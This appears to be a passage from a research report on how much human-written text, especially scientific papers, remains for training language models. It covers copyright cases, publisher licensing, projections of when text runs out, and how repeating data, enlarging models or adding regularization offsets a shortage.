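*Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case brought by 13 authors, showed that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen too. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, mainly because the authors had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books. The case is relevant to scientific text because LibGen also holds research papers. The Atlantic counted 81 million of them in March 2025, alongside 7.5 million books. At the previous section's average lengths of 2,900 and 7,500 tokens, the papers would contain between 0.23 and 0.61 trillion tokens. Many of them are behind publishers' paywalls. A developer willing to take pirated books could therefore have taken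 most of the paywalled literature the same way, but the dispute was over books, and the ruling does not establish that Meta trained on the papers.

Other lawsuits concern news articles, which matter less here than scientific text. Nature reports that The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and that eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital sued them in 2024. OpenAI called the Times lawsuit "without merit".

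### Deals with publishers

Some developers have paid for academic text. In May 2024, Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft that included an initial payment of $10 million. The same year, Wiley told investors to expect a total of $44 million from two deals. The first covered academic and professional books it had already published.

These deals prove that developers have legally obtained at least some paywalled specialist writing, but not how much. The companies announced prices rather than numbers of works, and a developer may not have trained on everything it licensed. The deals are also evidence against the idea that every large developer already had everything it wanted from pirate libraries, although a company might pay for works it already had to reduce its legal risk or to get cleaner files than pirated PDFs.

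### Testing a model for a particular paper

Researchers can also use a membership inference test to check whether a model trained on a particular paper. A model usually has a lower loss on text it has trained on, so the tester compares its loss on the paper with its loss on similar papers that cannot have been in its training data. If the loss on the paper is clearly lower, the model probably trained on it.

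It is difficult to tell whether a paper was in a model's training set because one document has a tiny effect. A 10,000-token paper is less than a billionth of Llama 3.1-405B's training text, and the model may have processed it only once, months before training ended. An easy, conventional paper can have a lower loss than a difficult one even if only the difficult one was in the training set.

Checking the tests requires models with public training data. Pythia is a common choice because all Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens from the Pile, in the same order. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several tests on Pythia in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most did barely better than guessing. Tests can have higher success rates when the "unseen" papers are all newer than the "seen" ones, but they may then only be detecting the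 papers' dates, since newer papers use newer terms and cite newer work.

A more convincing test is to give the model the start of a passage and see whether it continues word for word. Several hundred words of exact continuation are hard to explain unless the passage was in the training data, although the model may have learned it from a website that quoted the source. The test works best for famous books, which appear in many copies. A failure is almost no evidence that a passage was left out, because models cannot recite most of their training data. For ordinary papers, outsiders cannot currently use either kind of test to determine what share of a journal or an archive a company has used.

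### What websites are closing off

While developers were collecting text, website owners began to restrict access to it. Most use a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they don't want, and some also change their terms of use. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, measured the change in three widely used sets of cleaned web text. According to Nature, the restricted share of tokens from the best and most heavily used sources rose from less than 3 percent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 percent in 2024.

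Those percentages apply only to the best sources. In C4, one of the three datasets, about 5 percent of all tokens were fully restricted. Restrictions have probably spread since. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service.

A robots.txt file is a request, and a crawler can ignore it. It also doesn't affect earlier copies, so a company that saved a website in 2022 can still train on that copy, while a newcomer that obeys the file cannot get one. Longpre expects academic researchers to suffer most if developers have to pay for text, because they have the least money. Ai2 is in a similar position, since its crawler obeys these files. For the largest companies, restrictions mainly cut off new text, which was already too little to matter much at their scale.

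The audit covered websites in general, so it does not show how many university sites and paper repositories, the most important sources of scientific text, have closed to AI crawlers.

### How much of each source is gone

The judgements below are about developers as a group, so "used" means that at least some large developers, and probably most of the leading ones, have trained on the text.

**AI developers have already used nearly all of arXiv.** Google was training on more than half of the papers in 2022. The archive is free and about a thousandth the size of Qwen3's training set, so a developer that wants a model to be good at mathematics or physics has little reason to leave it out. The main unused part is text that filters removed, such as appendices.

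AI developers have already used nearly all open-access papers. The strongest evidence is Ai2's crawl and SK Telecom's totals, and both developers have less money than the leading companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory found that it had trouble reading PDFs mainly when they contained many equations and symbols, and it sent only 3 to 5 percent of pages to a slower but better system. A developer could therefore still gain something by rereading the same PDFs with better software.

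**AI developers have used some paywalled papers, but how many is unknown.** They licensed some and may have taken many more from pirate libraries, which hold tens of millions of papers, but the public evidence about what developers took from those libraries is mostly about books. This is the largest uncertainty about how much scientific text they have used. If the leading companies have used the paywalled papers, little published research is left for them to add. If not, they could still add perhaps a few hundred billion tokens, mostly from biology and medicine.

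**AI developers have used part of the supply of books.** Anthropic downloaded 7 million digital books, compared with an estimated total of 10 to 30 million, and scanned millions more from print. Use varies widely between developers. The planned data shares for A.X K2 imply only about 100 billion tokens of books, or roughly a million volumes, which is 1.2 percent of its training data. A company with enough money and time can still get more by buying and scanning printed books, as Anthropic did.

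**AI developers have probably not used most internal documents, but the amount they have used is unknown.** Companies have good reasons to keep their laboratory notebooks, engineering reports and records of failed experiments private. Some technology firms train on material from their own services. The transcription company Otter trains on transcripts after removing identifying details, while Zoom's terms rule out training on customers' content. Neither case is much evidence about the use of a drug company's files or an aircraft maker's test reports, and there is no good estimate of how many tokens those contain.

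## When public text is projected to run out

In the best-known projection, revised in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to be training on all the usable public text by about 2028 if current trends continue, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. Public text here means anything people have written and put on the open web, and they give no separate figure for scientific text. The projection combines an estimate of the supply with an estimate of how fast training sets grow, and the date is more sensitive to the growth estimate.

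### How the supply estimate works

Villalobos and colleagues began with the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. They multiplied the number of pages by the average bytes of text per page and the number of tokens per byte. This gave an estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the number of pages, which they had to estimate indirectly. They measured how often 100 words, some common and some rare, appear in a large sample of web pages, then looked up how many results Google reports for each. For example, if a word appears on 1 percent of the sample pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index has about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also about 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's ordinary search page shows about half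 as many results as the programming interface they used, so using its counts would lower the estimated supply to about 255 trillion tokens.

Dividing 510 trillion tokens by 250 billion pages gives about 2,000 tokens per page. But 1,000 random pages from RefinedWeb, a cleaned web dataset, averaged about 640 tokens. Most of the difference is probably menus, cookie notices and other clutter, which means many of the 510 trillion tokens aren't really writing.

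The next step keeps only the best 10 to 40 percent of the text, or 51 to 204 trillion tokens. Actual filtering falls within that range. FineWeb, a widely used public dataset, kept about 15 percent of its original tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024).

The last step multiplies the remaining text by 3 to 5, because a model can train on the same text several times and gain almost as much as it would from new text. Combining the uncertainties gives an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

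The 300 trillion figure is therefore effective data, which already includes repeated training on the same text. Dividing it by 3 to 5 leaves 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. Treating 300 trillion as the amount of good text on the web and then increasing it to allow for repetition would count the repetition twice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the public internet has about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, far below even 60 trillion, and describes existing datasets as approaching that limit. But Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, so 10 trillion is too low for all the text that developers find worth using. The report's figure is close to Epoch AI's 2022 estimate, which used a narrower definition of quality.

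### How fast developers need more text

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. In the first, they assumed that training sets would keep growing at their past rate of about 2.4-fold a year. Starting from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 in April 2024, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027.

The second uses the compute-optimal rule, D = √(20C/6). Under this rule, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs 408 trillion. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028.

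Strictly, the formula gives 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 300 trillion tokens, not 5 × 10²⁸. The difference hardly matters because it equals less than half a year of growth in compute for the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025).

Combining the two methods gives the 2028 median. Because demand grows quickly, even a large error in the supply estimate has a modest effect on the date. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger lasts only 2.6 years longer. The growth rate matters much more. If training sets grew 1.5-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would not reach 300 trillion until late 2031.

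If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, developers would have trained once on all the distinct text, 60 to 100 trillion tokens, between late 2025 and the middle of 2026. The 2028 date is one to two years later because developers could keep benefiting from repeating that text until then.

Overtraining brings the date forward. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers who overtrain fivefold would use the whole stock by 2027, and those who overtrain a hundredfold by 2025. If compute grows fourfold a year, the compute-optimal number of tokens doubles each year. Fivefold overtraining needs 2.2 times as many tokens, which brings the date forward by a little over a year, and hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as many, which brings it forward by about 3.3 years.

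Those two cases come from a simple model of a developer's profits. The developer has a fixed compute budget and uses 6ND of it for training and 2NI for generating I tokens for customers. Customers buy more when the language model is better or cheaper. If they respond only weakly to price, the most profitable ratio is close to the Chinchilla ratio. If they respond strongly to both price and quality, it can be about 100 times as high. Villalobos and colleagues tried a range of values for these responses instead of estimating them from sales, so their results show which choices could make sense but don't predict what developers will do.

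Developers can also continue training after the text runs out by making models larger. In the equation Epoch AI uses, one part of the loss depends on model size and another on the amount of data. Enlarging the model shrinks only the first part, so the gains eventually level off. With the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that larger models could still bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute-optimal scaling. Those gains would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute, enough for 3 to 6 years of slowing progress.

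### Why 2024 became 2028

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues projected that high-quality text would run out much sooner. Their median was mid-2024 when they extrapolated from past growth and early 2024 when they used the compute-optimal rule. For text of any quality, the two methods gave 2032 and 2040.

| | 2022 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Good text | Books, papers, news, code and selected web pages | The best 10 to 40 percent of the indexed web |
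| Distinct good text | About 11 trillion tokens | 60 to 100 trillion tokens (implied) |
| Allowance for repetition | None | 3 to 5 times |
| Effective data | About 11 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
| Yearly growth of training sets | About 1.7-fold | About 2.4-fold |
| Median date | 2024 | 2028 |

Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as good for training as edited sources, or better. They cite Penedo and colleagues, who built the filtered web dataset RefinedWeb in 2023 and found that models trained on it alone could beat models trained on curated collections. Because the web has far more text than libraries do, this raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Second, researchers found that models can train on the same text several times without much loss in performance, which raised the estimate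 by a further factor of 2 to 5.

Together these raise the stock 10 to 25 times. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that delays the projected date by 2.6 to 3.7 years, most of the shift from 2024 to 2028. If Epoch AI had kept the slower growth rate from the 2022 edition, the new date would have been even later.

The 2022 projection was more accurate about the size of training sets than its reputation suggests. In April 2024, almost exactly when projected, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens exceeded the estimated stock of high-quality text, about 11 trillion tokens. But Meta did not run out of text, because much of what it used was web text that the 2022 projection had not counted as high-quality. The 2024 projection could also prove to have undercounted usable text if developers find a use for text that current filters reject.

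### Scientific text runs short sooner

The first reason for the revision is weaker for scientific text. Better web filtering does not add research papers, and the upper estimate for all English papers is still 1.3 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues also compared their models mainly on general tests of reading and common sense, which provide little evidence of how well web pages can replace papers.

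Web pages can probably replace textbooks as training data, because course sites and forums have plenty of teaching material at high-school and undergraduate level. Research papers are harder to replace, because the details of an experiment or a proof often appear nowhere else.

The second reason applies equally to papers. Training on 1.3 trillion tokens of papers 3 to 5 times gives 3.9 to 6.5 trillion tokens of effective data. If papers make up a tenth of the training tokens, the low end of the usual share in 2022, the training set can grow to between 39 and 65 trillion tokens. Qwen3's training set is already close to the lower figure. The limit for text in general is 300 trillion. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a developer who keeps that share will reach the limit for papers about two years before the limit for text in general.

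The one-tenth share is only a custom, and a model may do just as well with a smaller one. However, limits on access could make the shortage worse. Epoch AI expects copyright disputes to have little effect on the total amount of text but thinks they could greatly affect the best sources, such as books.

### Training sets since the projection

Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from there, they would have reached 36 trillion tokens in spring 2025 and 86 trillion in spring 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in spring 2025, matched the projection at 36 trillion. But the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, from 2026, used only 33 trillion, less than half the projected 86 trillion. Among developers that disclose their totals, growth seems to have stopped for about a year. Growth in human-written text may have stopped earlier, since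 the recent totals include a good deal of synthetic data.

A shortage of good text would explain this, but so would limited computing power. SK Telecom left about half its candidate text unused because it had too few chips. Developers may also be using more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which doesn't need more web text. The companies with the most compute don't publish how much text they train on, so one of them may have trained on 80 trillion tokens.

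If the pause is real, the text will last longer than Epoch AI projected. Starting from 36 trillion tokens in mid-2026, training sets would reach 300 trillion in late 2028 if they went back to growing 2.4-fold a year, and in the second half of 2031 if they grew 1.5-fold a year. Both dates are within the published interval. A later date would not necessarily be good news for AI progress, since developers might have slowed the growth of their training sets because the remaining text was poor.

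### The dispute over tokens per parameter

The compute-based projection assumes that 20 tokens per parameter will stay the best ratio in training runs far larger than any used to measure it. Vladimir Nesov's *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best ratio at that scale could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

Suppose the optimal number of tokens grows in proportion to Cᵇ, where C is compute. The number of parameters then grows as C¹⁻ᵇ, and the ratio of tokens to parameters as C²ᵇ⁻¹. This ratio is constant if b is 0.5, but if b is 0.54, it grows as C⁰·⁰⁸ and more than triples between 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute used in the largest of these experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, and 5 × 10²⁸. Nesov compared four sets of experiments, and the table extends each to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B.

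| Experiments | Estimate of b | Tokens per parameter at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest estimate | 0.50 | 20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, highest estimate | 0.54 | 43 |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | 0.53 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 12 |
| Imbue, an AI company | 0.59 | 154 |

The developers used different datasets, which may explain some of the disagreement. None of them ran these experiments above about 10²² FLOP, so a forecast for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP extrapolates the results by more than six orders of magnitude.

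At 200 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1,290 trillion tokens, more than twice the unfiltered indexed web. But a ratio ten times higher raises demand by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which brings the crossing forward by only about 1.7 years. Nesov also points out that loss seems to become less sensitive to departures from the best ratio as compute grows. If so, a developer who is short of text can use a larger model and fewer tokens with little increase in loss, and the date when text falls below the ideal amount matters less.

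Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, worsen the shortage of text because they need more training tokens per active parameter. Each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, which makes better use of compute. But Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) cites measurements in which compute-optimal training needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter when one in 8 parameters was active, and six times as many when one in 32 was. Nesov multiplies these figures by the 40 tokens per parameter measured for Llama 3 and gets 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

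On that basis, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he thought the largest 2026 data centres could manage, would need 280 to 400 trillion tokens, compared with 115 trillion under the 20-token rule. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the sparser setting would need 1,400 trillion. He suggested that a developer could only approach that by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, probably with poor results.

This is a reasonable warning that compute-optimal training may exhaust public text before 2028, but the exact numbers deserve caution because they come from multiplying one uncertain extrapolation by another. Developers have also used less text than the calculation implies they would want, since the largest disclosed training sets are about a tenth of 400 trillion tokens.

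### Private text as a reserve

Epoch AI's supply estimate leaves out emails, messages and posts that only logged-in users can read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and cryptography, describes the private web as roughly 100 times as large as the public one. If all of the private web were usable text, it would amount to about 51,000 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues arrive at a much smaller number by estimating the text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit and dividing each total by the site's share of web traffic. The four results range from 140 trillion tokens (Reddit) to 3,000 trillion (Facebook), with a geometric mean of 760 trillion, which they expect to be right only to within a factor of ten. Messaging apps add over 1,000 trillion tokens. Emails add perhaps 625 trillion, based on a guess that only a tenth of them are unique.

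These sources come to roughly 2,400 trillion tokens, about five times the indexed web. The survey's larger figure isn't directly comparable, because it includes health data and financial records as well as writing. At 2.4-fold annual growth, a reserve a hundred times the size of the public supply would last about five more years. Epoch AI's smaller figure would last about two more years, if private text were as useful as public text and developers could get all of it.

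Neither condition is likely to hold. Competing companies own the platforms, and privacy law limits how they can use the messages. A company could train on its own users' text, but no single company has most of the text across the platforms. The reserve is even less useful for science, because the platform estimates leave out companies' internal reports and laboratory records.

Images and video do not change the date much either. Epoch AI estimates that they would add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens. That would nearly double the raw supply, but if the amount of data used for training grows 2.4-fold a year, it would delay the date by less than a year.

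### What Epoch AI has published since

Later in 2024, Epoch AI gave a simpler projection that assumed 500 trillion tokens of web text, with no adjustment for filtering or repetition. That would be enough for a training run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a limit Epoch AI expected to be reached in about five years, in 2029. The date is close to the earlier one because filtering removes most of the text, but repetition makes up for most of the loss.

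In 2025, Epoch AI wrote in *AI in 2030* that developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027, earlier than the 2028 median. That date would fit with developers finishing a first pass through the 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. In the same report, Epoch AI does not expect a lack of data to stop training runs from growing before 2030, because developers can turn to synthetic data, images and video. The newest research listed under Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, from April 2026 onwards, covers chips, data centres and the cost of running models, and includes no new estimate of the stock of text.

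## What a model loses when its text stops growing

A developer who has run out of new text can use extra computation to train a larger model, make more passes through the same text, or adopt training methods that help the model learn more from each pass. Each option provides part of the improvement that new text would have given, and an equation from 2022 gives a rough idea of how much.

### The loss equation

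Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one equation to the results of their 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N⁰·³⁴ + B/D⁰·²⁸

L is the loss of the finished model, and N and D are parameters and tokens processed, as in the compute formula. The constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. Even an unlimited model trained on unlimited text would have a loss of E, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text. Ten times more text cuts the third term roughly in half and leaves the second unchanged.

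The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied this equation to Gopher and Chinchilla in "chinchilla's wild implications". Gopher's small supply of text adds 0.251 to its loss, while its finite size adds only 0.052. By this equation, Gopher could not have matched Chinchilla through greater size alone, because even with infinitely many parameters, training on the same text would give it a loss of 1.941, compared with Chinchilla's 1.937.

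The argument depends on constants that turned out to be wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published chart, by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the equation again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482 and B = 2,085, with exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

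| Model | Constants | Cost of finite size | Cost of finite text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Original | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | Original | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Gopher | Refit | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | Refit | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

With the refit, an infinitely large Gopher would reach a loss of 1.949 and easily beat Chinchilla. It would match Chinchilla at about 2.2 trillion parameters, eight times its actual size. Even with the original constants, the infinite Gopher comes out slightly ahead if the constants are not rounded. Every version still supports the weaker claim that Gopher had far too little text for its size.

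### A larger model on the same text

Suppose a developer has finished a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, and now has ten times as much compute. With enough new text, the next run would have 6.5 trillion parameters and 129 trillion tokens, and by the original equation the loss would fall by 0.026. With no new text and a single pass over the existing text, all the extra compute goes into enlarging the model to 20 trillion parameters. The loss then falls by 0.014, 55 percent of the reduction with enough new text.

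The refit gives 88 percent instead of 55. With the original constants, finite text accounts for 0.063 of the loss at this scale. With the refit it accounts for only 0.022, so a model loses much less when its text stops growing. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), the main study of repeated text, includes a separate fit to the cleaned web dataset C4, which gives 83 percent. The 55 percent figure should probably be treated as a pessimistic case, since it rests on the constants that fit the evidence worst.

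A model with fixed text also falls further short with each increase in compute. Under the refit, the first tenfold increase brings 88 percent of the reduction in loss that new text would have allowed, the second 59 percent and the third 40 percent. An infinitely large model trained on the 41 trillion tokens would only match the gain from a 74-fold increase in compute with new text. Epoch AI calculated a similar limit, up to 100-fold, for a stock of 300 trillion tokens. With the original constants, the limit for 41 trillion tokens is only about tenfold.

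These estimates extrapolate a long way, because the largest dataset used to fit the equation had about 500 billion tokens and the example starts with 80 times as many.

### Repeating the text

The same developer could train a smaller model on the 41 trillion tokens several times. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much those extra passes help. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens in total and for as many as 1,500 passes. They always repeated the whole dataset, reshuffled it after each pass, and measured the loss on held-out text.

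In the clearest comparison of new and repeated text, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 178 billion tokens once, and an identical model was trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher. Scores on 19 language tasks also showed no significant difference up to about four passes. Further passes kept helping until about the sixteenth, though each added less. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training, so it would have been better to stop at that point.

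Muennighoff and colleagues summarised the results with a formula for effective data. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the repeat before it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as:

D' = U + U·R*(1 − exp(−R/R*))

D' replaces D in the loss equation. U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and exp(x) is e to the power x. The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the best fit was 15.4. After about 16 passes, the repeated tokens are worth 63 percent as much as fresh ones on average. D' never exceeds 16.4 times U, however many passes the developer makes.

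That ceiling is much less certain than the result for four passes. The full formula also discounts extra parameters, on the reasoning that a model can be too large for its text. When Muennighoff and colleagues discounted only the repeated tokens, R* dropped from 15.4 to 2.9, and the formula explained 74 percent of the variation between runs instead of 78 percent. Wu, Xiao and colleagues fitted the full formula to their own runs on up to 2.6 billion distinct tokens and got an R* of 4.4 (*When Data Is Scarce*, 2026).

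| Passes | Effective data if R* = 15.4 | If R* = 4.4 | If R* = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 3.2 × U | 2.9 × U |
| 16 | 10.6 × U | 5.3 × U | 3.9 × U |
| 31 | 14.2 × U | 5.4 × U | 3.9 × U |

The three versions roughly agree at four passes but differ almost fourfold at 31. In Epoch AI's projection, Villalobos and colleagues multiply the stock of text by only 3 to 5. They read the 2023 results as allowing a gain of 3 to 15 times, but cut the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

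For the developer in the example, about three passes are enough. Training a model with 6.5 trillion parameters for 3.2 passes through 41 trillion tokens gives the developer the 129 trillion training tokens it would have wanted. With R* at 15.4, those 129 trillion tokens are worth 123 trillion fresh ones.

| Use of ten times more compute | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes | Share of expected loss reduction, original constants | Refit |
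|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model and new text | 6.5 trillion | 129 trillion | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Larger model only | 20 trillion | 41 trillion | 1 | 55% | 88% |
| Larger model and repeated text | 6.5 trillion | 41 trillion | 3.2 | 98% | 98% |

The table leaves out the discount on extra parameters. Including it lowers the middle row to 44 percent with the original constants and 70 percent with the refit, but the bottom row only to 95 and 93 percent. If each repeated token were worth half a fresh one, the developer would still get 78 to 85 percent. So a few passes still recover most of the loss, at least if the effective-data approach is right. But the supply of text stays fixed, so the next tenfold increase in compute would require about ten passes, and the one after that about 32.

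### When another pass does harm

The effective-data formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with repetition, because D' only rises. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and removed such runs before fitting the formula. When a model does get worse, the usual cause is overfitting, where it improves on its training text by memorising details that don't help with other text.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, changed the equation to allow for overfitting. A repeated token counts in full towards D, but repetition adds a separate penalty to the loss. The penalty increases with the number of repeats (R) and the size of the model (N), and decreases with the amount of distinct text (U). In its simplest form it is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters,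 for up to 16 passes through the text. Their equation fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published results better than the effective-data formula did.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested the competing equations by training the model that each one predicted would be best for the same text and compute. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the predicted best choice under the ordinary Chinchilla equation was 700 million parameters and 10 passes, which gave a loss of 3.02. Under the effective-data formula it was 950 million parameters and 7 passes, which gave 2.96. Under the new equation it was 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, which gave 2.88. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the size of the model. Lovelace and colleagues' results instead support using a larger model and fewer passes beyond a certain amount of compute.

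The best number of passes also depends on the model's size and on whether the amount of text grows with it. Chai and Xiong (2026, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*) trained models of several sizes on the same 1 billion tokens of web text. The loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number stayed close to 4 at every size. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text in their main experiments, which is good evidence that nearly every developer short of text should make at least two passes.

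Chai and Xiong also found that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300. Developers who overtrain small models can therefore repeat their text more than those who train at the Chinchilla ratio. Qin and colleagues had reported the opposite trend. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' method of inferring the value of repeated tokens from a fitted equation, which can turn tiny errors in the loss into large errors in the amount of data.

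Neither kind of equation can be assumed to hold for the largest models. Chai and Xiong's penalty depends on the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens, so it would be the same for a tiny model and a huge one with the same ratio. In the example with 3.2 passes, the penalty comes to about 0.02 of loss per token, assuming 4.5 bytes of text per token. That would cancel most of the expected gain of 0.026, and the developer would do better with a larger model and a single pass.

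The same experiments imply a much better outcome if the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one stays constant as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter and 3.2 passes, that value is above half, so the developer keeps at least 78 percent of the gain. The two readings agree for small models but diverge for large ones, because the benefit of fresh text shrinks as models grow, while the fitted penalty does not. The largest model in Chai and Xiong's main experiments had 361 million parameters, and the model in the example has about 18,000 times as many. Only experiments on much larger models could show which reading is right.

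### Repeating only the scientific text

Scientific text runs short before web text does, so developers are likely to repeat it more. The upper estimate for all English papers is 1.3 trillion distinct tokens. If a developer with all of those papers wants 10 percent of the training tokens to be scientific, a run of 41 trillion tokens needs 4.1 trillion tokens of papers, or about 3 passes. A run of 408 trillion tokens, which is compute-optimal at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, needs 41 trillion, or about 31 passes.

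With R* at 15.4, three passes give 3.9 trillion tokens of effective data, 95 percent of what fresh papers would have given. The 31 passes give 18.5 trillion, or 45 percent. With R* at 4.4, three passes give 3.5 trillion and 31 passes give 7 trillion, the latter only about 17 percent of what fresh papers would have given.

These figures assume that repeated papers in a mixture lose their value at the same rate as a whole dataset that is repeated. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated everything the model read, so they did not test a mixture like this one, where the other 90 percent of the text is new. The calculation also leaves out anything the model learns about science from lecture notes, forum answers and other text in that 90 percent.

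Some evidence suggests that repeating part of a dataset does less damage than repeating all of it. Chai and Xiong trained models with 45 million parameters on mixtures of fresh text and a smaller set that they repeated up to 32 times. Every mixture did worse than fresh text alone, but the damage was about a quarter of what their equation for repeating whole datasets implied. Repetition also did less damage to larger models when the total training text grew with model size. Repeating half of the training text eight times raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte in a model with 45 million parameters, and by 0.022 in one with 1.2 billion.

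Repeating text can also harm a model. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating just 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times caused significant damage. The effect also depends on the type of text. When Chai and Xiong trained small models on one source at a time, loss on books had not risen by the sixteenth pass, while loss on computer code, which is more repetitive, was well past its lowest point. A scientific paper full of equations and LaTeX commands could behave like either books or code.

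Model size is another problem for the larger run. The model would have 20 trillion parameters, about 16 for every distinct token of scientific text, whereas the Chinchilla ratio is one parameter for every 20 tokens. If overfitting within a single subject depends on the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens, as it does for whole datasets, 31 passes over the text could give considerably worse results than the effective-data formula implies.

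Three passes through the scientific literature therefore look fairly safe, but 31 do not. The developer could avoid making that many by letting papers fall below 10 percent of the training text. Four passes would supply 5.2 trillion tokens of papers, about 1.3 percent of the 408-trillion-token run, and other text could supply the rest.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that this kind of substitution can work for general language skills. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing part of the ordinary text with Python code. Scores on the 19 language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the tokens. The tasks did not test physics, so this result does not show that code can replace physics papers.

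### Stronger regularization and ensembles

Most of the experiments so far used standard training settings, which developers chose for plentiful text. Several groups have since looked for settings that suit scarce text. The simplest change is to increase weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. Weight decay is a form of regularization, the general name for methods that discourage overfitting.

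In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. The best setting for weight decay, a form of regularization, was 30 times the usual one. With it, making the model larger kept lowering the loss on the same text instead of causing overfitting. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions (ensembling) lowered the loss further. By extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the full combination needed 5.17 times less data than a recipe with standard regularization to reach the same loss.

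An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every prediction requires all of its models. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed by training one smaller model to copy the ensemble's predictions. This model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 percent of the benefit. They also reported a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency when they used their methods for further training on mathematical text. That gain was for a model already trained on general text, so it should not be applied to pretraining as a whole.

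In separate experiments, Lovelace and colleagues found a similar effect from weight decay. Raising it to ten times the standard setting cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their limits on repetition may be too strict for developers who use it.

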